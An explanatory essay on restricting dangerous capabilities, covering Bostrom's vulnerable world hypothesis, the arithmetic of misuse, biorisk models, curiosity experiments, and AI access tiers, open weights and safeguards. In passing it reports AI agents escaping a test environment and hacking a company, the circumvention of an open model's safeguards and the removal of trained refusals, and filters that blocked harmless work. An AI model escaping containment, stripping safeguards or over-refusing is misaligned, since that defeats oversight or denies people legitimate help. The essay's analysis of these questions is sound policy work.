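# Should dangerous capabilities be restricted because some people would misuse them?

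## What does it mean to restrict a dangerous capability?

Some tools, bodies of knowledge and AI models could let one person or a small group do enormous harm. Whoever controls them has to decide who else may use them. One argument for limiting access to a few people is based on the claim that somebody will try the dangerous thing despite any warning. Terry Pratchett made this claim as a joke in his fantasy novel *Thief of Time* (2001). If someone put a large switch in a cave, labelled it the End-of-the-World Switch and politely asked people not to touch it, he wrote, the paint "wouldn't even have time to dry". In the passage, which is reprinted in Penguin's *7 of the best Terry Pratchett quotes* (2022), he attributes this to curiosity. Some people will do anything to find out whether it is possible, so someone could flip the switch without wanting the world to end.

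In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) imagines a world where physics is different and anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and Bostrom attributes this to luck. In his imagined world, nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to "see what would happen" destroy cities. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilization, even if doing so would badly harm them. The term applies whatever their motive, so it includes people who are merely curious as well as people who want to kill.

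### The argument in premises

Without the cave and the home-made bomb, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Some capability could cause a catastrophe. For AI, this depends on how much a model adds to what an attacker can already do.
2. Many people can reach that capability. Here the issue is arithmetic: why a handful of people in a very large population might be reason enough to restrict something.
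3. Some of those people will use it despite warnings. Several questions bear on this: whether warnings stop curious people, whether scientists and engineers hold back from dangerous experiments, how many people would choose to cause mass harm, and how misuse spreads across the users of AI systems.
4. Therefore someone should limit access to it.

The conclusion follows from the three premises only if two further assumptions hold. The first is that limiting access prevents harm, rather than just sending the would-be user to another method, target or supplier (criminologists call this displacement). The second is that the harm avoided outweighs the good uses lost, which defenders of wide availability dispute. Both assumptions are easy to miss in Pratchett's example because there is only one switch and nobody has a good use for it, which is true of very few real capabilities. Even if the premises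 and both assumptions are true, we still need a rule for who gets access.

### What the terms mean

A tool, a body of knowledge or an AI model has a dangerous capability if it could let its user cause very large harm. An AI model can have such a capability even if most of its users cannot access it. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results for OpenAI models running with their safeguards off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took over a simulated company network in every completed run, although AISI had not planted a route in. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. These results show what the models can do without safeguards, but they are weak evidence of how the models would perform against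 a well-defended company, because the network had no security staff watching it and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

AISI did not measure uplift, which is how much more a human attacker could do with the models than without them. A more capable model does not always give more uplift. A model that writes excellent attack code gives little uplift to an expert who could have written the code anyway, while a much weaker model might give a novice a lot.

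Misuse is the deliberate or reckless use of a capability to do harm. Someone who uses a dangerous capability recklessly, just to see what happens, is misusing it. Accidents are not misuse, and neither are attacks that a model makes without being told to. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* recounts how OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident was serious, but it was not misuse in this sense, and checking customers' identities would not have prevented it.

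Knowledge or tools are called dual-use when they serve both beneficial and harmful ends. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, an essay by Anderljung and Hazell for the research organisation GovAI, gives the example of drug-discovery models. Researchers used one to find more than 40,000 potential toxins, some of which were predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Beneficial and harmful uses overlap even more in computer security. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) points out that the abilities a security team needs to find and fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it.

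A restriction is any measure that limits who can use a capability or what it will do for them. Anderljung and Hazell call such measures "capabilities interventions" and distinguish them from two alternatives that act later, mitigating harm and responding to it. In the case of fake pornographic images of real people, a developer can restrict the capability by stopping its image generator from producing any sexual images. A social media platform can mitigate the harm by finding the images and stopping their spread. Courts can respond to the harm by punishing the person who made the images.

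Anderljung and Hazell prefer later measures where they work, because earlier ones tend to block whole classes of legitimate use along with the misuse. They call this the misuse-use tradeoff. For example, a model that is never allowed to mention violence cannot help someone analyse a war novel. They still argue for restriction in some cases, especially when the possible harm is severe, when later measures do little on their own, or when a developer can target the restriction narrowly.

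### Forms of restriction, from weakest to strongest

1. A warning leaves the capability where it is and relies on people to heed it. Pratchett's sign is the pure case. A written usage policy is no stronger unless somebody enforces it: the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), for example, forbid extortion and election interference even to approved security professionals. Strictly speaking a warning is not a restriction at all, since it limits neither who can use a thing nor what the thing will do, but it marks the zero point of the scale.

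2. Refusal of some requests keeps a model open to everyone and blocks certain uses of it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, runs behind classifiers, programs that sort requests by risk. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), they block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), the writing of exploits and most biology research, and an older Claude model answers instead. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with the previous version and says that the protection is as robust as before. If that is right, many of the earlier blocks fell on harmless work.

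3. Monitoring and account bans look at what a user does over time. Anderljung and Hazell describe developers who flag the users that consistently produce harmful output and then cut back their access. With an accurate enough filter, most customers would hardly notice. The weakness is timing, since a pattern only shows up after some of the misuse has gone through.

4. Checking users, or trusted access, reserves a capability for people whose identity and purpose the provider has verified. An individual who applies for the lowest tier of Anthropic's programme shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the security work they do. Most members must also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, and Anthropic can withdraw access at any time. Only organisations can apply for the higher tiers, which permit offensive work such as building exploits.

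5. Delayed release holds a capability back for a fixed time. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai first gave its model GLM-5.3 only to vetted security partners. After two weeks of safety evaluation, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, it published the model under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it. A delay is strict while it lasts and worth nothing afterwards except for what defenders did with the time, so its place on this scale is debatable.

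6. Leaving knowledge out of training changes the model itself. A developer can filter texts on a hazardous subject out of the training data, in the hope that the model never learns it. Anthropic did something related with Fable 5.2 and its sibling Mythos 5.2, as Help Net Security describes: during training it limited the gains in certain skills that could speed up AI development, and held them at roughly the level of an earlier model. Those skills concerned AI research and not weapons, and Anthropic capped them without removing them. It says that related abilities, such as general coding, did not suffer.

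7. Withholding altogether means that nobody outside a small group gets the capability. The physicist Leo Szilard attempted this in the 1930s, when he tried to persuade colleagues not to publish on nuclear chain reactions. Bostrom describes the bind he was in: without an explanation few colleagues would stop publishing, and the explanation itself spread the dangerous idea. A case from December 2026 has a similar shape. OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had gone to the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

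Developers usually combine several of these measures. Governments can also act earlier, on the inputs to AI development. Anderljung and Hazell mention US export controls on AI chips and suggest that cloud computing companies could check who their customers are.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Where an AI model runs determines which of these measures its developer can still use after release. A model is stored as a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. A hosted model's file stays on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and users send requests over the internet. Because every request passes through those computers, the developer can still add a filter, close an account, or switch the model off.

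A company can do the last of these, as Anthropic did in June 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive from President Trump that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

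Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run a copy on their own hardware. The developer never sees the user's requests and has no account to close. Cybernews uses "open-source" in a stricter sense, for models whose developers also publish the training data and source code.

Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 several safeguards, according to a news report by Baptista and Chen: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring are software around the model, so someone who has the weights can leave them out. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but they can be weak, and a user can remove them with further training. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100%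 of the time. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. They published this for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so an independent replication would be useful.

Leaving knowledge out of training is the only measure on the list that might still work after someone downloads the model, and even then Anderljung and Hazell warn that users of an open model can put removed capabilities back. They add that nobody can undo an open release, even if it leads to severe harm. The same is true of published knowledge. As Bostrom writes, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." In biology, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that not everybody can buy a synthesis machine. The companies could then refuse orders, whereas a manufacturer can't control how a machine is used after selling it.

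Hosting does not give complete control either. A rival can send a hosted model huge numbers of requests and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says this happens on an industrial scale and can reproduce Claude's capabilities without its safeguards. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic also says its newest countermeasures cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%.

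### The position in late 2026

The leading American developers now limit who can use some of their strongest models' capabilities. Anthropic sells Fable, which has cyber and biology blocks, to everyone and keeps Mythos, the same underlying model with looser safeguards, mainly for organisations it has verified. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra broadly but reserved its full cyber capabilities for a limited group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). Since October, developers have mostly expanded access for people who pass their checks, even as the restricted capabilities have grown. Anthropic enlarged its verification programme on 6 October and loosened Fable's filters in November. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. It planned to extend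 access within weeks to every customer approved for its advanced security tier, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. Open-weight models follow a few months behind. In early December, the gap was about three months on the general index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). On Epoch AI's cyber index it is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

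## Why might a handful of people be reason enough to restrict something?

In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom imagines that people can make atomic bombs at home and considers what a government could do once the recipe existed. If the United States banned nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, the physicists it shut out would wonder why, some of them would work out the answer, and scientists in other countries would find it on their own. If the government went after the ingredients instead, the police could seize batteries and window panes, but broken glass would still lie all over the landscape, and no civilization can give up metal. In the version Bostrom describes as optimistic, people abandon the cities, live without electricity and face execution on the spot for owning forbidden materials. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left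 who can build a bomb.

Bostrom generalises the story with the image of an urn from which humanity draws balls, each representing an invention. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey, while a black one would by default destroy the civilization that drew it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing highly illegal things, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including those of the apocalyptic residual. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death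 of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

Of the dangers Bostrom sorts under the hypothesis, the one that matters here is what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the residual's actions make devastation extremely likely. The more destructive a single incident is, the harder the technology can be to use and still pose this danger. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive in that world, although a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that sought nuclear and biological weapons, would be far more dangerous. He then imagines that the same five people could spend the year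 making a biological agent that would kill billions in a single release. In that case he thinks civilization would probably last only a few years. Although the two weapons take the same effort to make, a restriction that would be excessive for the bomb could be much too weak for the pathogen.

Bostrom expects somebody to act because any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting this kind of destruction. He adds people driven by ideological hatred, revenge or delusion to the nihilists, extortionists and curious people of the thought experiment. He points to malicious hackers, who already act from greed, ideology and curiosity, but grants that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would break into a computer.

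### The arithmetic

Suppose N people can use a dangerous capability, and each has the same chance p of using it in a given year. Each person then holds back with probability 1 − p. If they decide independently, the chance that everyone holds back is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them uses it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| People able to act (N) | Chance that each acts (p) | Expected acts (N × p) | Chance of at least one act |
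|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | about 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | about 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

If each person has a one-in-a-million chance of acting in a given year, a population of a million has a less than even chance of a year with no such act, while a population of 30,000 has a very good chance of one. In the last two rows, halving the chance per person from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000 halves the expected number of people who would act, but the chance of at least one act only falls from 99.995% to 99.3%. When the expected number of acts is well above one, small reductions do little to prevent disaster if a single act is enough to cause it. When the expected number is well below one, it roughly equals the chance of an act, so halving either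 the population or the chance per person roughly halves the danger.

Restriction is appealing because nobody knows how to make the average person a thousand times less destructive, but whoever controls a capability can sometimes cut the number of people who have it from a million to a thousand. If p is 1 in 100,000, that cut lowers the chance of at least one act from near certainty to about 1%. This assumes that the remaining thousand are no worse than average. If the people who try hardest to get access are the ones who want to misuse it, p rises as N falls, and some of the gain disappears unless somebody vets them.

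The risk also depends on s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, so the expected number of catastrophes is N × p × s. Suppose N is a million, p is 1 in 100,000 and s is 1 in 1,000. Ten people try, but the expected number of catastrophes is only 0.01, and halving p is worthwhile again because it cuts the risk from about 1% to about 0.5%. So it matters a great deal whether s is tiny or close to one, as it is in "easy nukes".

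Policies differ in which number they act on:

- Withholding a capability, licensing it, or keeping the knowledge secret reduces N.
- Punishment, warnings and efforts to draw people out of extremist movements aim at p. Background checks lower the average p of those who get access, by turning away the riskiest applicants.
- Interception by the police and defences such as vaccines reduce s. So does an AI model's refusal to help with the hard part of a job, at least for a user who cannot do that part alone.

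Bostrom doubts that punishment would be enough to deter misuse of a sufficiently destructive technology, even if the police caught every culprit, because some of the few people who would misuse it do not care what happens to themselves.

### Two models of biological risk

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) used the same formula to estimate how long a civilization lasts once many of its members can end it. He was partly interested in why astronomers have found no other civilizations. E is the number of people, groups or states that control a civilization-ending technology, and P is the yearly chance that each one uses it. The probability that a civilization survives y years is (1 − P)^(Ey). Setting this to one half gives a median lifetime of about 0.7/(E × P) years.

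Sotos puts E at about two for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilization to have a median lifetime of a thousand years, each of them could have at most a 0.035% chance of acting in any year. As a stand-in for E in biotechnology, he counted the names on papers about genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015 and listed in PubMed, a biomedical database. He found about 1.6 million names, almost 180,000 of them on five or more papers. He thinks a few innovations could quickly raise E to 10,000. If each of those people had a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of acting, the median lifetime would be about 700 years, but the risk would reach 1% within ten years, which is not long to develop a vaccine. He also imagines a million hospital workers who routinely engineer viruses to treat cancer. To keep the ten-year risk at 1%, each of them would need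 a yearly chance below one in a billion, which he calls "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature".

The model makes strong assumptions. It treats actors as independent, holds E and P constant, and sets s at one, meaning that the first use always ends civilization. Sotos concedes that far fewer people engineer organisms than publish on genetic techniques, and E should include only those who could both make a weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. The 180,000 authors have relevant skills, but nobody knows what fraction of them could do both. Sotos also notes, however, that a growing E shortens the time available. If the number of capable people grows by 1% a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

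An earlier model by Cooper (2013), which Sotos describes, gives a much longer lifetime from what look like worse conditions. Cooper assumed that each of ten billion people had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills half the population, and found a mean of 8,000 years before extinction. Despite that long average, the model implies about a thousand releases in the first year. Cooper counted extinction as a population below 4,000, so the 8,000 years presumably consist mostly of a period when few people, and therefore few attackers, are left.

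In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) treated the chance of success in much more detail, asking whether the greater biological threat comes from the many people with few resources or the few actors with a lot of them. In their model, an actor has to pass through a chain of independent steps between forming an intention and causing an event. The chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, and power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. The model still finds that a strong actor is the likely culprit if an event happens, but weak actors can quickly overtake strong ones as the number of steps falls.

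Suppose, using invented numbers, that one strong actor has a 90% chance of passing each step needed to cause harm, and a hundred weak actors have a 50% chance each. Over ten steps, the strong actor succeeds about 35% of the time, while the weak actors together can expect about 0.1 successes. Over two steps, the strong actor succeeds 81% of the time, while the weak actors can expect 25 successes. Anything that removes steps, such as a kit, a commercial service or a capable AI model, therefore changes who the dangerous people are, as well as making everybody a little more dangerous. A policy of monitoring a few states and large organisations might then focus on the wrong actors.

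### How far to trust the numbers

The formula multiplies N, p and s as if they were independent, but they may be related. People who want to kill on a large scale may tend to lack the skill to do it, partly because it takes tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and which written instructions do not convey. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* cites interviews with the group that first synthesised poliovirus, which suggest that even virologists familiar with the system find the work slow and difficult to repeat. How dangerous a piece of information is also depends on who has it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* contrasts nuclear weapon designs, which only a large state could use, with a flaw in banking software, which one person could exploit. So N has to be the number of people who could carry out the act, which may be a very small fraction of those who have read how.

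Montague (2023) objects to the risk-chain model in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*. He argues that one step towards a catastrophic biological agent is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier steps, and that neither better biotechnology nor AI removes that obstacle. If so, only a well-resourced actor who intends harm could succeed, and access controls on large numbers of biologists would do damage for little benefit. Montague would rather have intelligence agencies look for the large footprint of a serious weapons programme. His case is theoretical, as he acknowledges, and it depends heavily on whether that step stays hard.

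*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. It argues that bioterrorism has been rare and mostly ineffective because the technology was difficult, and that plenty of people would have used it if it had been easy. The record of attacks cannot settle the matter, because a shortage of motivated people and a shortage of capable ones would both produce few attempts and few successes. If the post is right, lowering the technical barrier would lead to more attacks even if p stayed the same.

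P is the weakest point in any of these calculations. With Sotos's E at 180,000, the median lifetime of civilization is about 40 years if P is one in ten million and about 3,900 years if P is one in a billion. Neither figure for P comes from data. Researchers have tried to measure how common destructive intent is, but no survey could measure a rate as low as one in a billion.

Uncertainty on this scale also makes it less likely that someone will act than the formula suggests when given the average p. Sotos says that letting P vary around its mean makes survival less likely, which is correct if it varies between people, since one person who is certain to act is enough to end everything, but wrong if everyone shares a single value and we don't know what it is. Suppose p is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 million, with a million people able to act. Putting the average, about 1 in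 20,000, into the formula makes an act nearly certain. The right answer is about 50%, because an act is almost certain if p is high and has a chance of about 1% if p is low. Confidence in the formula's result therefore depends mostly on confidence in a guess about p.

A different method gives much lower figures. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* includes what it calls a naive extrapolation from past deaths in biological and chemical terrorism. In those data, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about three times less likely. If that pattern holds for much larger attacks, the chance that a given attack kills more than five billion people is about 0.000014. At one attack a year, that would happen roughly once every 70,000 years, whereas Sotos predicts that civilization will last decades to centuries. Averaging the two estimates would be a mistake because the extrapolation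 assumes that future attackers will have the same sort of tools as past ones, which is the point in dispute, while Sotos assumes that a civilization-ending tool already exists.

People also don't act independently. Bostrom expects the idea to become more tempting after the first attack, when everyone has heard of it, so one act can raise p for the whole population. Organised groups, however, can make it more likely that no one acts in a given year. If the expected one act among a million people becomes a one-in-ten chance of a group of ten acting together, the chance that no one acts that year rises from 37% to about 90%. But the group might be more competent than ten loners, which would raise s.

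Defences can reduce s over time, and Bostrom allows for this when he writes of vulnerabilities that open and later close. Sotos is more pessimistic, because a vaccine is useless until someone has manufactured and distributed it, perhaps in billions of doses, and leaders have to decide to use it in time. He also argues that if life allowed a million different attacks, and each took a year to counter, the danger would last for a million years. This assumes that every attack needs its own defence, but better air filtration, which Bostrom lists among the protective technologies worth promoting, would help against many airborne agents at once.

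The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is moving towards "easy nukes". Responding to Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he noted that many people in technology claim it is getting easier for small groups to do great damage with guns, germs, planes or computers, but that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago, and Sandberg, co-author of the risk-chain model, who in 2018 had looked for a strong trend in the damage small actors do and found none. Hanson also suspects that unlikely and extreme scenarios lead to bad policy, much as lawyers say that hard cases make bad law. He is especially concerned about this when people examine the extreme scenarios that favour more government and neglect those that favour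 less.

The lack of a trend is good evidence that danger is not steadily increasing. It is weaker evidence against a black ball, which by definition nobody has drawn yet and which could arrive without gradually worsening incidents beforehand. Still, Hanson's challenge means that someone who wants to restrict a particular capability now should be able to explain why it would be an exception to such a long-standing pattern.

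### Could society shrink the residual instead?

Restricting access does not change the would-be destroyers themselves. The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks Bostrom pays too little attention to where they come from. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković points out that the apocalyptic residual has no fixed membership, any more than the richest 1% does, and that policy could make it smaller. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a physics graduate who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, loses all faith in humanity, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant part of the residual, so resisting totalitarianism and deradicalising people would reduce the threat.

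He also sees a danger of a vicious circle, in which surveillance meant to catch the residual could drift towards totalitarianism and produce more people who want to destroy everything. By the formula, a state that made attacks ten times less likely to succeed but ten times more common would gain nothing.

Ćirković's evidence for the effect is a novel and scholarship on totalitarian thinking, and he doesn't estimate how much of the residual the effect explains. He also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance to find the black balls while they are still in the urn. Such a map would be useful to anyone deciding what to restrict, although he admits that critics may find the task too complex.

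Bostrom had already argued in 2019 that shrinking the residual would help less than it seems to. He estimates that halving it would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the next such technology will be. It may be about equally likely to let an average person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion, or everyone. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization therefore spans about four powers of ten. Halving the residual lowers the number of potential attackers by about 0.3 of a power of ten, or 7.5% of that range. Bostrom and van der Merwe write in *How vulnerable is the world?* that in many of these cases one person could devastate civilization alone, so the residual would have to disappear almost entirely.

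The same argument is equally strong against a restriction that only halves the number of people with access, since N and p enter the formula in the same way. It also depends on attempts being likely to succeed. If they nearly always fail, halving the number of people who try removes almost half the risk, and Ćirković's proposal looks much better. Even Bostrom makes an exception for the early years of a technology. While only specialists in a certain type of laboratory can use it, screening applicants to those laboratories more closely could make a real difference and allow time for other measures.

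### The price of full protection

Once a very easy means of mass destruction is widely known, neither secrecy nor control of materials can much reduce the number of people who try to use it (N). Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment, which is at least 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If all of them tried, and one success were enough for disaster, keeping the expected number of disasters to 0.01 would require each attempt's chance of success (s) to be about one in 800,000.

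Bostrom's answer is preventive policing strong enough for states to intercept almost anyone who starts to prepare such an act. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI systems interpret the recordings in real time and flag suspicious behaviour to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He estimates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. Every country would have to take part, because one state that refused could shelter the person who kills billions. He chose the Orwellian name "freedom tag" to remind readers how else a government might use the device.

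The financial cost of such a surveillance system is its smallest drawback. Bostrom warns that despots could use it to crush rebellion, an intolerant majority could force its views on everyone, and people who know that they are always being recorded might stop saying anything unusual. Waiting until the danger is obvious does not solve the problem, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only days or hours before it was needed. A government could build the system early and leave it mostly switched off, but Bostrom admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody ever uses the system that way. He does not say whether the protection would be worth it.

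He suggests starting with narrower measures in the fields where a black ball seems most likely. In biotechnology, these include background checks for some laboratory staff, better tracking of key materials and equipment, and stricter know-your-customer rules. They would restrict freedom far less than the Panopticon, but he acknowledges that they would protect against only some of the scenarios, and perhaps only for a while.

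## Do warnings stop curious people?

A warning costs far less than a background check, and it leaves a capability available to people with good reasons to use it. If warnings reliably stopped people who were merely curious, restrictions would be needed only against those who want to do harm. Pratchett's joke depends on curious people ignoring warnings. Psychologists have tested a similar claim, mostly by leaving students alone with devices that give electric shocks.

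### Pens that might give a shock

*The Pandora Effect* (Hsee and Ruan, 2016) reports four experiments on whether people expose themselves to something unpleasant just to find out what will happen. In the first, 54 students waited in a laboratory for what they thought was the real study. They could pass the time by clicking ten pens, supposedly left over from an earlier experiment. Half the students saw five pens with red stickers, which would give a shock, and five with green stickers, which would not. The other half saw ten pens with yellow stickers and knew only that some had batteries. The shocks were about 60 volts, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* (2016).

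The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* reports that students clicked about five yellow pens, which might or might not shock them. Students with labelled pens clicked about three, one harmless green pen and two red pens they knew would shock them. Uncertainty made people click more, but even with clear labels they chose more painful pens than harmless ones, perhaps because a pen that does nothing is dull. Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good* says that half of the pens were live. If that was true of the yellow ones, five clicks would give about two and a half shocks, compared with two in the labelled group, so accurate labels would have reduced clicking much more than shocks.

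In the second experiment, each student had ten pens of every colour, and they again clicked the yellow ones most. Pacific Standard's *Aren’t You Dying to Know What This Story Is About?* describes the third, in which 53 students sat at a screen with 48 buttons that played sounds. A button marked "nails" played fingernails on a chalkboard, one marked "water" played running water, and one marked "?" played either with equal chance. Students who had 44 question marks pressed 39 buttons on average, and students who had only four pressed 28, though no button played anything more pleasant than running water. Those who pressed more buttons felt worse afterwards, so they were not simply enjoying themselves.

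In the fourth experiment, people online could click on obscured pictures to reveal insects such as centipedes and cockroaches. When they first had to predict how they would feel about their choice, they clicked on fewer pictures and felt happier. A warning that makes people imagine the outcome might therefore work better than a bare statement that something is dangerous. But people would have to stop and think about it, and some people in the experiment still clicked after making a prediction.

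Hsee and Ruan conclude that people want to resolve uncertainty for its own sake, even when they expect the answer to be bad. The first way a warning can attract someone, then, is by raising a question that only the forbidden act will answer. Pratchett's sign says exactly what the switch does, as a red sticker does for a pen. But anyone who doubts that a switch in a cave could end the world is still uncertain, like a student with yellow pens, and can find out only by flipping it.

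These experiments are weaker evidence about warnings than they seem. Nobody told the students to leave the pens alone, and the researchers had more or less invited them to click. It is also unclear whether danger adds to the appeal. Yagi et al. (2023) pointed out that researchers did not yet know whether the desire to resolve uncertainty is stronger when people expect bad news or equally strong for any unanswered question.

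### Shocks that people had already felt

Uncertainty doesn't seem to be the only reason people choose to shock themselves, because many students in an experiment published in 2014 did so after learning what the shock felt like. Timothy Wilson and colleagues gave 55 undergraduates a mild shock and asked whether they would pay to avoid another. They then left each student alone for 15 minutes with nothing to do but think or press a button that repeated the shock. Twenty-five students (45%) pressed it, including 71% of the men and 26% of the women. Most of them did so once or twice, but one person took 190 shocks.

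Wilson and his colleagues thought the students shocked themselves to escape their own thoughts, which they found unpleasant. Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) reanalysed the data in *Is thinking really aversive?* and disagreed. Of the 42 students who had said they would pay to avoid the shock, 57% never pressed the button, and the 18 who did had enjoyed their thoughts no less than the others. Fourteen of those 18 said they pressed it out of curiosity or interest in the shock. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that they had at first expected people to enjoy thinking, but the data had changed their minds.

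The dispute matters here because it is easy to give bored people something else to do, but curious people want the thing itself. Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, tried to separate the two explanations in four experiments. To make sure the shocks hurt, they adjusted the current until each person called it slightly painful, then added 30%.

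| Experiment | People analysed | What was new | Gave themselves a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | Familiar, weaker, stronger and random shocks | 88.6% |
| 2 | 59 | Everyone tried each button beforehand | 79.7% |
| 3 | 34 | One button gave no shock at all | 88.2% |
| 4 | 91 | Some people had help in thinking pleasant or unpleasant thoughts | 59.3% |

Across the four experiments, about three quarters of the participants shocked themselves, well above Wilson's 45%. The third experiment is hard to explain as an escape from thinking, since a harmless button would have been just as good a distraction. In the fourth, people given pleasant thoughts pressed about as often as everyone else. Eder and colleagues also found no overall difference between men and women, so the large gap in Wilson's much smaller sample may have been due to chance.

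The researchers favour curiosity as the explanation. Part of their evidence is that fewer people shocked themselves in the second experiment, after trying every button, than in the first. This comparison is weaker evidence than they suggest. Their test appears to treat the 88.6% from the first experiment as an exact benchmark, although it comes from only 70 people. Comparing the two samples directly gives a one-tailed p-value of about 0.08, which psychologists would not usually count as significant. The median number of shocks also rose from 10 to 22, which would be surprising if trying the buttons had satisfied people's curiosity. In the third and fourth experiments, where the researchers recorded the timing, people pressed most in the first few minutes. That fits curiosity better, although novelty wearing off would produce much the same pattern.

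These studies used stronger shocks and several times as many people as Wilson's study did, and they replicated its finding that many people will shock themselves. The pen experiment still needs its own replication, because its first study had only 27 people in each group.

### Taking a known risk

A person might ignore a warning because curiosity makes the danger look smaller than it is. If so, better information about the risk should help. Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) tested this with magic tricks in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*. Participants watched a trick, rated their curiosity about its secret, and then saw a wheel of fortune that showed their chance of winning, from one in six to five in six. If they chose to gamble, they might learn the secret after the experiment if they won, but could expect an electric shock if they lost. On other trials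 the prize was food, and the participants had not eaten for at least two hours.

In the first experiment, greater curiosity about a magic trick made the 32 participants more likely to gamble, and it increased their gambling about as much as the desire for food did. In the second, 29 people also estimated their chances of winning before they decided. Their curiosity again predicted whether they gambled but had no detectable effect on their estimates, so they seem to have understood the risk and taken it anyway. Another 61 people made similar choices in a brain scanner, half of them with trivia questions instead of magic tricks, and they too gambled more often when they were more curious.

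People in all three groups still gambled less often as the chance of a shock rose. So a warning that states a higher probability of harm should deter some people, even if they are curious. The harm here was also very small. Lau and colleagues set the shock to be uncomfortable but not painful, and nobody received one during the task.

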